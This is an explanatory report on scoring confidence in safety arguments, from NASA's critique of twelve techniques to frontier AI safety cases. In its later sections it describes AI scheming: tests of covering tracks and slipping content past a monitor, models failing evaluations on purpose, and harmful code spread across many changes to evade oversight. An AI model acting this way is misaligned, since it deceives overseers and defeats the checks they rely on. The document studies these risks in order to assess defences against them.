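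An assessor using subjective logic can still check soundness first and use opinions afterwards. Bloomfield and Rushby could answer that ordinary probability can also distinguish missing from contrary evidence, with a distribution over the failure rate instead of a single figure, and Herd, Heinemann and colleagues concede that it can represent this kind of uncertainty. Opinions add a standard way to carry the distinction up the tree, but they require more inputs and use operators that an assessor can easily misapply.

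## When does an overall score hide a serious weakness?

Most proposals for scoring safety arguments include a worked example whose result looks sensible. Graydon and Holloway, whose NASA study supplied the cases of the incompetent engineers and the faulty pitot tube, point out that one such result can't show that a technique works in general. They looked for absurd results instead, because a single one is enough to show that nobody should rely on the technique alone.

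### Twelve techniques and their worked examples

Graydon and Holloway collected twelve techniques from fifteen papers by searching the web and research databases, following references and going through the work of particular researchers. Five use Bayesian networks, six use Dempster-Shafer theory or a related theory, and one uses weighted averages. They wanted as many proposals as they could find and did not sample systematically, so their results can't show how often scoring goes wrong in practice.

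The NASA team first tried to reproduce each worked example, to make sure they understood the technique. They managed this at least roughly for ten of the twelve, often with difficulty. Cyra and Górski had not published some of their functions, so the team needed access to their software. For the technique of Denney, Pai and Habli, the team had to find the missing inputs by trial and error. Duan and colleagues confirmed that one of their own published figures was wrong.

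The team then altered the examples, making some changes that should matter a great deal, such as evidence that a hazard was out of control, and some that should not matter at all, such as listing the same hazards differently. They kept the original weights and rules where possible, so that nobody could blame the results on badly chosen inputs.

The team found counterexamples for nine of the twelve techniques. It could not test the other three, because two had no worked example that it could reproduce and Hobbs and Lloyd's example was too unclear to vary.

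### One bad branch among many

The clearest counterexample uses the method of Ayoub and colleagues, which splits each score into sufficiency, insufficiency and uncertainty, much like belief, disbelief and uncertainty. The safety claim is that the developer has dealt with all 21 identified hazards. Mathematical proofs show that the design eliminates the first 20, and each proof scores 0.8 for sufficiency. The last hazard is catastrophic, but a fault tree analysis and tests, which together score 0.815, show that it is rare enough. The method averages the 21 scores with equal weights.

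Suppose somebody entered the wrong premises into the proof software for hazard 20, so the proof doesn't show what it was meant to. Graydon and Holloway lower its sufficiency to 0.05 and raise its insufficiency to 0.9. The sufficiency of the safety claim becomes (19 × 0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.765. In another version, the proof is fine but operating records show that hazard 21 occurs far more often than the limit allows.

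| Case | Sufficiency | Insufficiency | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All evidence in order | 0.801 | 0.101 | 0.099 |
| Worthless proof for hazard 20 | 0.765 | 0.139 | 0.096 |
| Hazard 21 occurs too often | 0.777 | 0.127 | 0.096 |

Ayoub and colleagues set no pass mark, but they reject one example because its uncertainty is very high compared with its sufficiency. All three cases pass by that standard. The 21 hazards have equal weights, so a single hazard can change the result by at most 1/21, or about 0.05.

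Graydon and Holloway use the term "masking" for an overall score that hides a serious weakness, and they found it in six techniques. It can happen with only four scores, as in an example from Zeng, Lu and Zhong, who use a modified version of Dempster's rule to combine confidence in four safety requirements. When confidence in all four is very high, the rule assigns 0.988 of the belief about the top claim to "very high". When confidence in one of them drops to "very low", the figure is still 0.973. The rule treats the scores as four reports about a single requirement, so the three that agree outweigh the one that doesn't. But each score is about a different requirement, and the system has to meet all four.

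Masking can also affect a single claim. In a variant of Duan and colleagues' X-ray scanner example, a proof gives a belief of 0.95 that the software is correct, and a failed test gives a disbelief of 0.95. Fusing the two gives a belief and a disbelief of about 0.49 each. If the developer adds a fairly weak inspection of the source code, with a belief of 0.6 and no disbelief, belief rises to 0.51 and disbelief falls to 0.47. But the test may have failed because of a wrong compiler setting, which neither the proof nor the inspection could reveal. Engineers normally investigate a failed test before they decide to overlook it, but they may skip the investigation if the combined score looks good.

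In the same variant, belief that the whole scanner is safe stays at about 0.90. This is easier to defend because the separate hardware timer alone would give a belief of 0.81.

### Does checking soundness first solve the problem?

Bloomfield and Rushby agree that masking is a concern and concede that most methods, including their own, react little to one weak sub-claim among many. Their defence is that a soundness check comes before any scoring. No assessor would accept the claim about hazard 20 as true based on a worthless proof, so the case would go back to the developer and nobody would calculate the 0.765.

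That is a good answer when the assessor knows the claim is weak. To see what happens when the assessor doesn't know, suppose a parent claim has 20 equally weighted sub-claims. The assessor has 0.95 confidence in 19 of them, and the table shows the results for different levels of confidence in the last one.

| The last sub-claim | Soundness check | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, and the assessor gives it 0.95 | Passes | 0.95 | 0.36 |
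| The assessor gives it 0.05 | Fails | 0.905 | 0.02 |
| The assessor gives it 0.7 and accepts it as true | Passes | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| False, but the assessor gives it 0.95 | Passes | 0.95 | 0.36 |

In the second row, the soundness check does all the work. Without it, the company could still report an average above 0.9.

The third row is the case where Bloomfield and Rushby expect scores to help, because a purely logical check cannot record that a claim is true but less certain than the others. The 0.7 is a useful warning to anyone who reads the individual scores, but the average drops by only about one percentage point. The product falls by more than a quarter, so it is a better warning. The sum of doubts is zero in every row, so it doesn't help here.

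In the last row, neither the soundness check nor the score can reveal the assessor's mistake, because both depend on the same mistaken belief, so somebody else has to look at the evidence.

How well supported a claim appears can depend heavily on who reviews it. In a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argued that the model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. One premise was that people under the company's ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. The company described the support for this premise as "threat modelling and examples". *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that outside reviewers found no formal threat modelling, worked examples or data behind the premise, and concluded that the support was really "an intuitive analogy".

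The reviewers also found counterexamples. In 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million, although nobody was hiding anything. An assessor who trusted the label might have accepted the premise and given it a high score. The review took six people about a day a week for three months, so a soundness check of this quality requires substantial work before scoring starts.

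### Rules that overreact

A rule that multiplies confidence can't hide a failed branch, but it can give an equally low score when every branch is well supported. Cyra and Górski use such a rule where every sub-claim is necessary. Graydon and Holloway tried it on 20 hazards, with certainty that 4 were under control, very high confidence for 13 and high confidence for 3. The result was "very low confidence" that the system was safe. They got the same result when 19 hazards were certainly under control and the claim about the last had almost no support. A regulator couldn't reject the second system on its score without also rejecting the first.

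Bloomfield and Rushby say they stopped recommending the product for general use because of results like this. In February 2025, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* reported that they expected the NASA findings not to apply to their method. But the method still relied on the product and the sum of doubts at that time, so this finding did apply.

The conjunction that Herd and colleagues use for divided claims also prevents strong parts from compensating for a failed one, but it has the same drawback. Even when such a rule correctly gives a low score, the score doesn't show whether the argument has one large weakness or twenty small ones.

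### The same hazards, counted differently

An average of confidence scores, like an average of ratings, can change when the analyst merges or splits hazards, even if the system and the evidence stay the same.

Graydon and Holloway tested this on the version with the worthless proof by merging the first 19 of the 21 hazards into one. They report that sufficiency fell from 0.765 to 0.079 and uncertainty rose to 0.868, which made an acceptable argument unacceptable.

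The figure of 0.079 is an arithmetic error. After the merger there are three hazards, whose scores add up to 0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815 = 1.665, and this sum was divided by the old total of 21 instead of by 3. Dividing by 3 gives a sufficiency of 0.555, with insufficiency at 0.37 and uncertainty at 0.075. A drop in sufficiency from 0.765 to 0.555 is still large for a change in how hazards are counted. But uncertainty remains low compared with sufficiency, so the argument would not fail the method's own rough test.

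In one test of Yamamoto's weighted average, nine of ten hazards get the top rating of 2. The tenth gets −1 because the only evidence is the responsible engineer's opinion that it probably isn't under control. The average is 1.7, and averaging that with a rating of 2 for the completeness of the hazard list gives the top claim 1.85. If the analyst merges the nine top-rated hazards into one, the top claim gets 1.25, and the nearest grade on Yamamoto's scale changes from "strongly satisfied" to "satisfied".

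Bloomfield and Rushby give a simple example of how an average can hide a weak sub-claim. Two sub-claims with confidences of 95% and 50% average 72.5%. If the developer replaces the first with ten smaller sub-claims, each at 95%, the average rises to (10 × 95% + 50%) / 11 = 90.9%, even though the other sub-claim is still at 50%.

They consider the example contrived for two reasons. First, they expect an argument of this kind to divide naturally, leaving the developer little freedom to choose how to divide it. Second, where there is some freedom, they expect confidence to adjust. If a developer cuts one test campaign into ten parts, each part justifies less confidence than the whole campaign did, so the parent's score should not change wildly.

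The second reason holds for ten pieces of evidence about one claim, but fails when the developer splits the claim into narrower ones. If an assessor is 95% confident that ten hazards are all under control, their confidence that each one is under control must be at least 95%, because the broad claim can't be true unless all the narrow ones are. Keeping the average at 72.5% would require lowering confidence in each narrow claim to about 75%. Splitting the claim therefore raises the average, and an assessor can't honestly correct this by lowering the scores.

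The weighted average that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend contains a better answer. Its weights are shares of the total concern, so if the two original branches each have half, the ten new sub-claims must divide one half between them and get 0.05 each:

10 × 0.05 × 95% + 0.5 × 50% = 72.5%

The split then makes no difference. The 21-hazard example also stays at 0.765 if the merged hazard gets 19/21 of the weight. So the equal weights cause the problem. Graydon and Holloway report that whenever the papers supplied weights for an argument over hazards, they weighted the hazards equally, and they gave no other guidance on choosing weights. Better weights don't prevent masking, however, because a hazard with 2% of the weight can still fail completely and lower the overall score by at most two percentage points.

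### Is a counterexample just misuse?

Graydon and Holloway expected some defenders to say that the counterexamples used implausible scores, weights or rules. They warn that this reply risks the "No True Scotsman" fallacy, in which someone claims that no Scotsman does a certain thing, then dismisses any Scotsman who does it as not a true Scotsman. A defender can protect any scoring method this way, by deciding after each bad result that the user applied it wrongly.

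A defender who claims that real divisions aren't arbitrary can still call any troublesome division unnatural after the event. This defence would be stronger with a rule, fixed in advance, for how to divide a claim and set the weights. The reply about soundness avoids this problem because Bloomfield and Rushby require the soundness check before anyone sees a score, so an assessor who skips it has broken a stated rule.

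A defender of a technique could also accept the counterexamples but argue that it is accurate in most ordinary cases. Graydon and Holloway agree that this might be true, but showing it would take studies of typical analysts scoring typical arguments. They found only two tests involving people, and neither established that the scores were right.

### A hazard list nobody trusts

A score can also barely change when confidence changes in a condition on which everything else depends. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues assess each argument step with a standard pattern of Bayesian network. In their example, the premise is that the developer has eliminated hazards A and B, and the conclusion is that the system is safe. One node represents whether the list of hazards is complete. Graydon and Holloway changed only the confidence in that node.

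| Confidence that the hazard list is complete | Confidence that the system is safe |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 89.996% |
| 85% (original example) | 89.460% |
| 0.1% | 86.404% |

An assessor who was almost certain that the developer had missed a hazard would still report 86% confidence in safety. All three results fit a simple formula:

confidence in safety = 90% × (1 − 0.04 × probability that the list is incomplete)

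The 90% is the confidence that hazards A and B are gone, and even a hopelessly incomplete hazard list reduces it by at most one twenty-fifth. This happens because, in one of the network's tables, the premises usually count as adequate even when the list is incomplete. Zhao and colleagues themselves called the figures in that table "very arbitrary".

Nešić and colleagues trace results like this to the figures experts supply for situations where a premise is false. Their lower limit leaves those situations out, so if completeness is one of the premises, the limit can't be higher than the confidence in completeness.

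Bloomfield and Rushby get a similar result by treating completeness as a side-claim and multiplying. With 90% confidence in the sub-claims, their rule gives 89.9% when confidence in the list is 99.9%, and 76.5% when it is 85%. With 0.1%, it would give 0.09%, though they would reject such an argument as unsound before calculating anything. (They misquote the NASA figure as 0.01% and so print 0.009%.)

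This is their most convincing reply, because the protection is built into the calculation. It works only if the completeness of the hazard list is entered as a side-claim. The three robotaxi branches average 0.85. If the assessor has 0.001 confidence that the list is complete and enters this as a side-claim, the result is below 0.001. If the company's diagram instead shows completeness as a fourth sub-claim with equal weight, the average is still 0.64. Duan and colleagues' original diagram put completeness in a box for background information, so the calculation left it out.

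Multiplying the scores also can't correct the error of an assessor who wrongly believes the list of hazards is complete. People who have overlooked a hazard don't know that they have, and may well give the list a score of 99.9%.

Standard network patterns can lose other vital information. The manual of the European SERENE project has a pattern that scores the frequency and severity of failures separately, then derives safety from the two. Graydon and Holloway imagined a good system and a bad one with the same four frequencies and the same four severities. The worst failure is among the rarest in the good system and is the most common in the bad one. Multiplying each frequency by its severity and adding the results gives an expected harm of about 1 for the good system and about 1,000,000 for the bad one. (The NASA table lists 10 for the good system.) The pattern gives both systems the same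 safety score because it doesn't record which frequency belongs to which severity. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude from such cases that people should build a network for each argument rather than reuse a generic pattern.

### Three checks for any scheme

A reader can repeat the main NASA tests on any scheme without knowing much of its theory, by taking a finished example and changing the inputs while keeping the scheme's rules and weights. The table shows two of these tests on the robotaxi case, which starts with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8. The weighted average uses weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

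| Rule | Original score | Remote operations set to 0 | Driving hazards split into five claims at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Weighted average | 0.865 | 0.705 | 0.865 |
| Product | 0.61 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Product of doubts | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.9999997 |

To check whether the overall score hides a weakness, a reviewer can set one branch to zero, or to full disbelief if the scheme allows it, starting with the branch that has the smallest weight. If the top claim needs every branch, its score should collapse. Of the methods compared here, only the product does this. A small change is right only if the remaining branches would be enough by themselves, which is what the product of doubts assumes.

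Splitting a strong branch into five narrower ones should leave the total unchanged if the system and the evidence stay the same. The weighted average stays the same if the new branches share the old weight. The product falls to 0.40 if each narrower claim keeps the old score of 0.9, but narrower claims deserve more confidence. If the five claims are independent, a score of 0.9 for all of them together means about 0.98 for each, and the product returns to 0.61. The same correction makes the plain average worse, raising it to about 0.93.

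One way to check whether an overall score hides a serious weakness is to remove all support for the claim that the hazard list is complete, by setting confidence in that claim to 0 or, in subjective logic, its uncertainty to 1. Confidence or belief in the top claim should then almost disappear. If it doesn't, the scheme may treat completeness as one item in an average, a weak link in a network or a note beside the diagram. In each case, the reader needs the assessor's confidence in the hazard list as a separate figure.

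## What happened when safety arguments for frontier AI were scored?

In early 2025, a group at Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce tried Bloomfield and Rushby's method, as it then stood, on a safety case for a frontier AI model. The case is an inability argument, which claims that the model can't cause serious harm by helping with cyber attacks because it lacks the skill. The group published the results in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*.

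They started from a template that Arthur Goemans and colleagues published in 2024. Its top claim, that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, has two sub-claims. One is that the system would not give attackers meaningful help with conventional attacks, even without safeguards. A company can test this by giving the model hacking tasks. The other is that the system poses no risk of new kinds of attack, which a company can't test directly because nobody knows what such an attack would look like. The argument therefore relies on noticing new attacks after release and taking the model offline before they do much damage.

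### The seven-day claim

The group filled in hypothetical details for this part of the case. One claim is that the company can detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. It has three sub-claims, one for each stage:

- Detection: monitoring detects every new type of cyber attack within one day.
- Revision: the company updates the safety case within five days of detecting the attack.
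- Removal: the company takes the system offline within one day of the top claim becoming false.

The side-claim is that the stages follow one another without delay. Each stage also has a side-claim about its evidence, for instance that a rehearsal of the emergency shutdown was representative of real conditions. The group made up all the scores for illustration.

| Claim | Confidence given the evidence | Confidence in the side-claim | Result by product | Result by sum of doubts |
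|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Revision | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Removal | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Offline within seven days | – | 0.8 | 0.17 | 0 |

Multiplying the three stages gives 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56, or about 21.8%, and the last side-claim lowers this to 17%. The sum of doubts gives zero even without that side-claim, because the doubts about the three stages under that rule (0.60, 0.20 and 0.50) add up to 1.30, which is more than 1.

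Bloomfield and Rushby returned to the example in December 2025, leaving out the last side-claim. Multiplying the scores for the stages is exact for this step, even though the stages are not independent, as multiplication normally requires. The deadline for revision runs from detection, and the deadline for removal runs from the failure of the top claim, so the 81% and 56% already assume that the earlier stages worked.

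The 21.8% figure is exact only as the probability that every stage meets its own deadline. The parent claim needs the total to stay within seven days, so a company that took two days over detection and three over revision would still be in time. Setting the side-claim aside, 21.8% is therefore a lower limit on the parent claim's probability. The figure also depends on the assessor having scored revision on the assumption that detection came within a day, which the wording doesn't quite guarantee.

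The Arcadia group then worked out what scores would give 95% confidence in the seven-day claim. The calculation uses three scores for the evidence and four for side-claims. If all seven are equal, each must be about 99.3% under either rule. The group doubted that anyone could justify such a figure for a claim like removal, which is a forecast of whether executives would switch off their own product. They thought confidence in a complete case could easily fall to zero. Bloomfield and Rushby's newer formulas don't help with this step, because the conditional chain gives the same result as multiplying the scores.

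A low score may also be correct here. One defeater for the claim that monitoring catches every new attack within a day is that some new kinds of attack have stayed hidden for weeks. The group thought this defeater was quite likely to hold up. If it does, the claim is false, and an assessor who checks soundness first should not calculate anything. To continue the exercise, the group assumed that only a minor doubt about timing remained.

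Even a minor doubt needs a risk assessment before anyone accepts it, and this led to circular reasoning. The company relies on monitoring because it can't foresee new attacks, but to judge how much late monitoring matters, it would have to estimate the harm from those attacks. The group suggested putting more effort into resilience, so that the safety case depends less on such estimates.

### A panel of language models

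For claims that involve a forecast, the group proposed scoring with the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. They had no time to recruit experts, so they used copies of OpenAI's language model GPT-4o-mini. Fifty copies shared 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst, and each gave a probability. The process stopped when the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. The final average gave the most weight to the copies whose answers had varied least between rounds.

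The group first tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. All were posted after the model's training data ended, and the answers were known by the time of the test. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. It did better even though the humans sometimes had more than six months of extra information. But the panel also gave less extreme answers, and a cautious forecaster can be well calibrated without being good at telling which events will happen. The panel's members tended to disagree more on questions the panel got wrong, though the pattern narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053).

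The panel then estimated how likely each of the template's eight defeaters was to prove justified. The group ran the whole procedure ten times.

| Defeater | Mean estimate | Standard deviation over ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' own datasets undermine the evaluation | 73% | 4 points |
| Cyber risks grow faster than monitoring can follow | 71% | 6 points |
| Serious attacks stay undisclosed | 69% | 5 points |
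| Combined test scores miss real capabilities | 68% | 5 points |
| Developers have incentives not to shut a system down | 67% | 6 points |
| Evaluators under pressure bias the tasks | 66% | 4 points |
| Developers can't see how others enhance the model | 62% | 7 points |
| Models scheme and get around fine-tuning | 19% | 5 points |

The small spread, which the group saw as a strength, shows that the procedure gives similar answers each time. But fifty copies of one model share the same training and are likely to make the same mistakes. The panel's estimates for seven quite different doubts also fell within 11 points of one another, which suggests that each estimate may mean little more than "probably". The weighting makes this worse because a copy that never changes its estimate gets more influence, whether or not it is right.

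Taken literally, the estimates would undermine the template. The first defeater alone leaves at most a 27% chance that none of the eight defeaters is justified. If the eight were independent, the chance would be about 0.03%. The group expected developers to remove most of these doubts through further work, so the figures apply to a draft. The seven-day calculation used none of these figures. The group still thought the approach was promising, and expected developers to use human experts for now, perhaps with help from models.

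### Which doubt to investigate first

Developers also have to decide which doubts to investigate first. The group would start with doubts about the logic of the argument, followed by those that could force the largest changes to the system or the case. For the rest, they propose a score:

priority = (probability that the defeater is justified + gain in confidence if it is refuted) / effort

Every input lies between 0 and 1, and the developer can weight each one. The group compared two defeaters with all weights set to 1, again using made-up inputs.

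| Defeater | Probability | Gain | Effort | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New attacks stay hidden for weeks | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.6 | 1.38 |
| Managers under pressure ignore the shutdown procedure | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.85 |

Under the product rule, refuting the first defeater would raise the evidence score for detection from 0.6 to 0.85, and confidence in the seven-day claim from 0.17 to 0.25. Refuting the second would raise confidence in that claim only to 0.20.

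The order is sensible, but the formula is weak. It adds the probability to a much smaller gain in confidence, so the gain hardly affects the score. A defeater with a probability of 0.9, no effect on confidence and an effort of 0.6 would score 1.5 and rank first. The group noticed the difference in size and advised developers to test how sensitive the ranking is to the weights. The formula also counts the gain from refuting a defeater, yet it gives higher scores to defeaters that are less likely to be refuted. Multiplying the gain by the probability of refutation would fix both problems when the aim is to raise confidence. In this example, it gives the same order.

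The group agreed with Bloomfield and Rushby that the product and the sum of doubts are useful mainly for comparisons. They thought producing the scores could still improve a safety case, but that a more realistic goal might be for developers and regulators to reach a detailed shared understanding of the risks.

### Weighing DeepMind's tests

Some of the same people later took part in the external review of Google DeepMind's scheming case, published in April 2026 as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Stephen Barrett led both the 2025 study and this review, and Robin Bloomfield was on the review team.

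DeepMind argued that a model would need two abilities to cause severe harm by scheming: stealth equal to that of the best humans, and basic situational awareness, which means knowing facts about its own circumstances and being able to use them. The evidence has a branch for each ability, with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on most of these tests.

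For each claim, the reviewers judged whether the results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false, which is the comparison Good's measure is based on. They chose one of five grades: strong confirmation, moderate confirmation, weak confirmation, mixed or neutral, and disconfirmation.

| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests capture the ability that matters | Moderate | Weak |
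| The model does poorly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model lacks the ability in real use | Weak | Weak |

The evidence therefore moderately confirms what the model did on DeepMind's tasks but only weakly confirms the claims that matter for deployment.

The reviewers found two tests in the stealth branch informative. One required the model to cover its tracks over several steps, and the other required it to slip forbidden content past a monitor. A third test required long-term strategic rule-breaking, but a model could fail it by being bad at planning. The reviewers learned little about stealth from the other two. In one part of the review they call these two weak as evidence, but in another they count them as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim, so even verdicts given in words can be inconsistent within one document.

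The reviewers gave three reasons for not reporting figures. The first is that the likelihoods would be highly subjective. Good's measure requires an estimate of how often a stealthy model would fail these tests, and such a model might fail on purpose. Suppose a model without the ability fails 95% of the time, while a model that has it and tries its best fails 10% of the time. A failure is then 9.5 times as likely if the ability is absent. But if a stealthy model has a 50% chance of failing deliberately, it fails 55% of the time overall, and the ratio drops to about 1.7. Reviewers can't tell from test scores alone whether the 50% estimate is right.

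The second reason is that the evidence overlaps. In nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness, the model has to realise that it can't finish a task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. If each result were twice as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, eleven independent results would raise confidence from 0.5 to 0.9995, but three would raise it only to 0.89.

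A more precise calculation would not settle the main disputes, which were about what the tests measure and whether the results carry over to real use. For example, the tests mostly covered single sessions, while a deployed model might build up awareness through stored memory.

The two reviewers who did the weighing said it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but they found the outputs "not directly useful" and recommended the exercise only if time permits. The case still had unresolved defeaters, so the team did not assess confidence in the top claim. They followed the soundness-first rule more strictly than the 2025 study had.

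### A risk below 1 in 10,000

The 2025 study had suggested stating a probability in the top claim instead of making the claim absolute and scoring belief in it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, using a fictional company, RobotCorp, whose robots work beside people. The company wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write software for its products. The top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty, counted over the lifetime of the products.

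The case divides this limit among three kinds of harm: 1 in 20,000 for harm involving human malice, 1 in 40,000 for mistakes by the agent and 1 in 40,000 for scheming by the agent. These shares add up to the limit. The scheming share has to cover both harmful product code and direct attacks on the company's own systems, but the draft gives all of it to product code, leaving nothing for the attacks.

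Nobody has derived the 1 in 10,000 figure or assessed confidence in it, which Barrett and colleagues list as an open defeater. They also changed the decision that the case supports from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for more safeguards and evidence. The 1 in 10,000 is therefore a target, and most of the evidence for the new safeguards is marked "to be gathered".

Direct experience could hardly support such a figure. An assessor who starts by treating every possible rate of harm as equally likely (a flat prior) would need about 30,000 independent three-month periods without unacceptable harm to become 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. For one company, that is about 7,500 years. Thirty thousand companies could provide the data in a single quarter, but only if their agents, robots and safeguards were alike. Even then, the data would have to include any injuries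 that code written in that quarter caused years later.

Gathering evidence about each safeguard separately is more practical. The case has one branch on code oversight, which should catch harmful changes before they enter the product, and another on physical limits that work whatever the code does. Suppose the agent is certain to attempt one harmful change. If oversight misses 1 in 200 such changes, and the physical limits fail to stop 1 in 200 of those that get through, the risk is 1 in 40,000. With the same kind of prior, catching all of about 600 planted changes would give 95% confidence that oversight misses no more than 1 in 200. If the company had equally good evidence for the physical limits, confidence that both figures hold would be at least 90%.

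This calculation depends heavily on its assumptions. Ten attempts instead of one would raise the risk to about 1 in 4,000. The planted changes must also be as hard to spot as those of the attacker described in the case, who codes at least as well as the company's best reviewer and can spread one harmful feature over many changes. Testers less skilled than this attacker could plant 600 changes and still learn little about the real risk. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that the safeguard against attacks spread over many changes has no standard precedent, so nobody knows what success rate to expect.

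A third branch reuses DeepMind's inability argument, but Barrett and colleagues expect to drop it. DeepMind's argument was about use inside Google, under Google's oversight. The reviewers had also taken "severe harm" to include losses above $1 billion, a hundred times RobotCorp's limit, and showing that a model can't cause the larger loss is little evidence that it can't cause the smaller one.

### Verdicts in words

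Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues through numbered claims much as a safety case does, but grades most of them in words. One claim is that severe misalignment that broadly affects a model's behaviour without the company noticing is "very unlikely". Four sub-claims each give a reason to consider such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The parent claim is therefore stronger than any of its sub-claims, which makes sense if the four reasons are separate arguments for the same conclusion. If "unlikely" meant a doubt of 0.2 and "somewhat unlikely" 0.35, multiplying the doubts for four independent reasons would give about 0.005. But if a model good at hiding misalignment could defeat all four, the doubt might stay near 0.2. It isn't clear from the verbal grades how far the company allowed for this.

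METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, also gave its verdict in words. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

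This verdict shows which part of the argument it depends on most. A reader can therefore tell that it may not hold for a more capable model, even if the safeguards stay the same. A bare "0.95" would not show this. But nobody could check "low" against a limit like RobotCorp's. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

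METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* (2026) followed in November and drew on much wider access to non-public data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models, as they stood in mid-July, was low, but it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. A single score for the whole section would have combined a claim that METR accepted with one that it doubted.

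## Are the scores repeatable and worth their cost, and how should they enter a decision?

The panel of language models gave similar estimates every time the Arcadia group ran it. But people assess most safety cases, and there is less evidence about how consistently they score an argument. Graydon and Holloway found only two relevant tests, an experiment with students and a survey of experts, in the papers on the twelve techniques they reviewed.

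### Would the same person give the same score twice?

Cyra and Górski ran the experiment with 31 master's students in three groups of about ten. Each group worked on a different kind of argument step. The students judged how strong the inference was and chose weights for the premises. Then they were given ratings for the premises and rated the conclusion on a five-point scale. They rated the same conclusions a second time from the same premise ratings.

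A student's two ratings differed by a root-mean-square of 0.62 to 1.03 grades, depending on the kind of step. This measure gives large differences extra weight. It would be 0.62 if 38% of the ratings moved by one grade and the rest stayed the same, while 1.03 means that ratings moved by about a whole grade.

The results of Cyra and Górski's method differed from the students' ratings by 0.66 to 1.10 of a grade. The method therefore seems to agree with the students about as well as they agree with themselves, which Graydon and Holloway call encouraging. But this comparison favors the method, because the difference between two ratings by one student contains two random errors, while the difference between one rating and the method's result contains only one. If the errors are independent, a method that perfectly captured each student's average opinion would differ from their ratings by only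 0.44 to 0.73 of a grade.

Cyra and Górski also used the same data to set the method's parameters and test it, and they don't mention holding any back for the test. Each group rated only five example steps, and experienced assessors might rate them differently. The repeat ratings show how consistent each student was, not how far the students agreed with one another. A method could also match everyone's ratings and still be wrong, because the ratings themselves could be wrong.

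The survey, by Nair and colleagues, is weaker evidence. Twenty-one safety experts watched a presentation of the questionnaire method and rated their agreement that it would lead to more accurate assessments of evidence. Four strongly agreed, nine agreed and eight were neutral. Graydon and Holloway warn that people in such surveys may give the answer they think the researchers want. The experts were also making predictions, because they had no data on how accurate the method was.

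### Three tests that would show more

Graydon and Holloway propose three kinds of study:

- Repeatability: several people score the same argument with the same method. If their scores differ widely, the method isn't measuring confidence. Similar scores aren't enough, since a method that always reports "medium" is perfectly repeatable.
- Stability: several people write acceptable arguments for the same system, and assessors score them all. Large differences would mean that the score depends too much on how the author happened to arrange the argument.
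- Prediction: researchers collect past safety cases and check whether systems with higher scores had fewer accidents.

The prediction test is the most valuable and the hardest to run, because accidents are rare and companies usually keep their safety cases confidential. Suppose systems with high scores have an accident in 1% of years and systems with low scores in 2%. Researchers would need about 2,300 years of operation in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would also have few low-scoring systems to observe, since a regulator that takes scores seriously will keep most of them out of service.

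The repeatability test needs only a few assessors and an afternoon or two, but researchers have tended to study their formulas instead. For example, Diemert's *Confidence in dynamic assurance cases* evaluates Certus, the language for rating claims in words, by analysing how belief spreads through an argument, how sensitive the results are, what the language can express and how the work grows with the size of the case. It also applies Certus to a safety case for a ventilator. This shows how Certus behaves once someone has entered the ratings and rules, but not whether two teams would enter similar ones.

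### What practitioners use

For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases. They averaged 16 years of experience in assurance. Nine had worked on cases in the car industry, six in defence and four in aviation, with some overlap.

All 19 used some form of review to gain confidence in a case. Twelve had used defeaters and nine had used checklists. Only two had used a numerical method on a real system, although another 13 knew of such methods.

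Thirteen of the 19 had a negative opinion of numerical methods. Some didn't know whether the methods worked, and feared that managers would trust a baseless number because numbers are reliable elsewhere in engineering. Others thought a case contains too much detail to reduce to a figure, or doubted that experts could turn their knowledge into the inputs the methods need. One expected that a regulator who saw "86% confidence" would ask for proof, leading to a long argument about mathematics.

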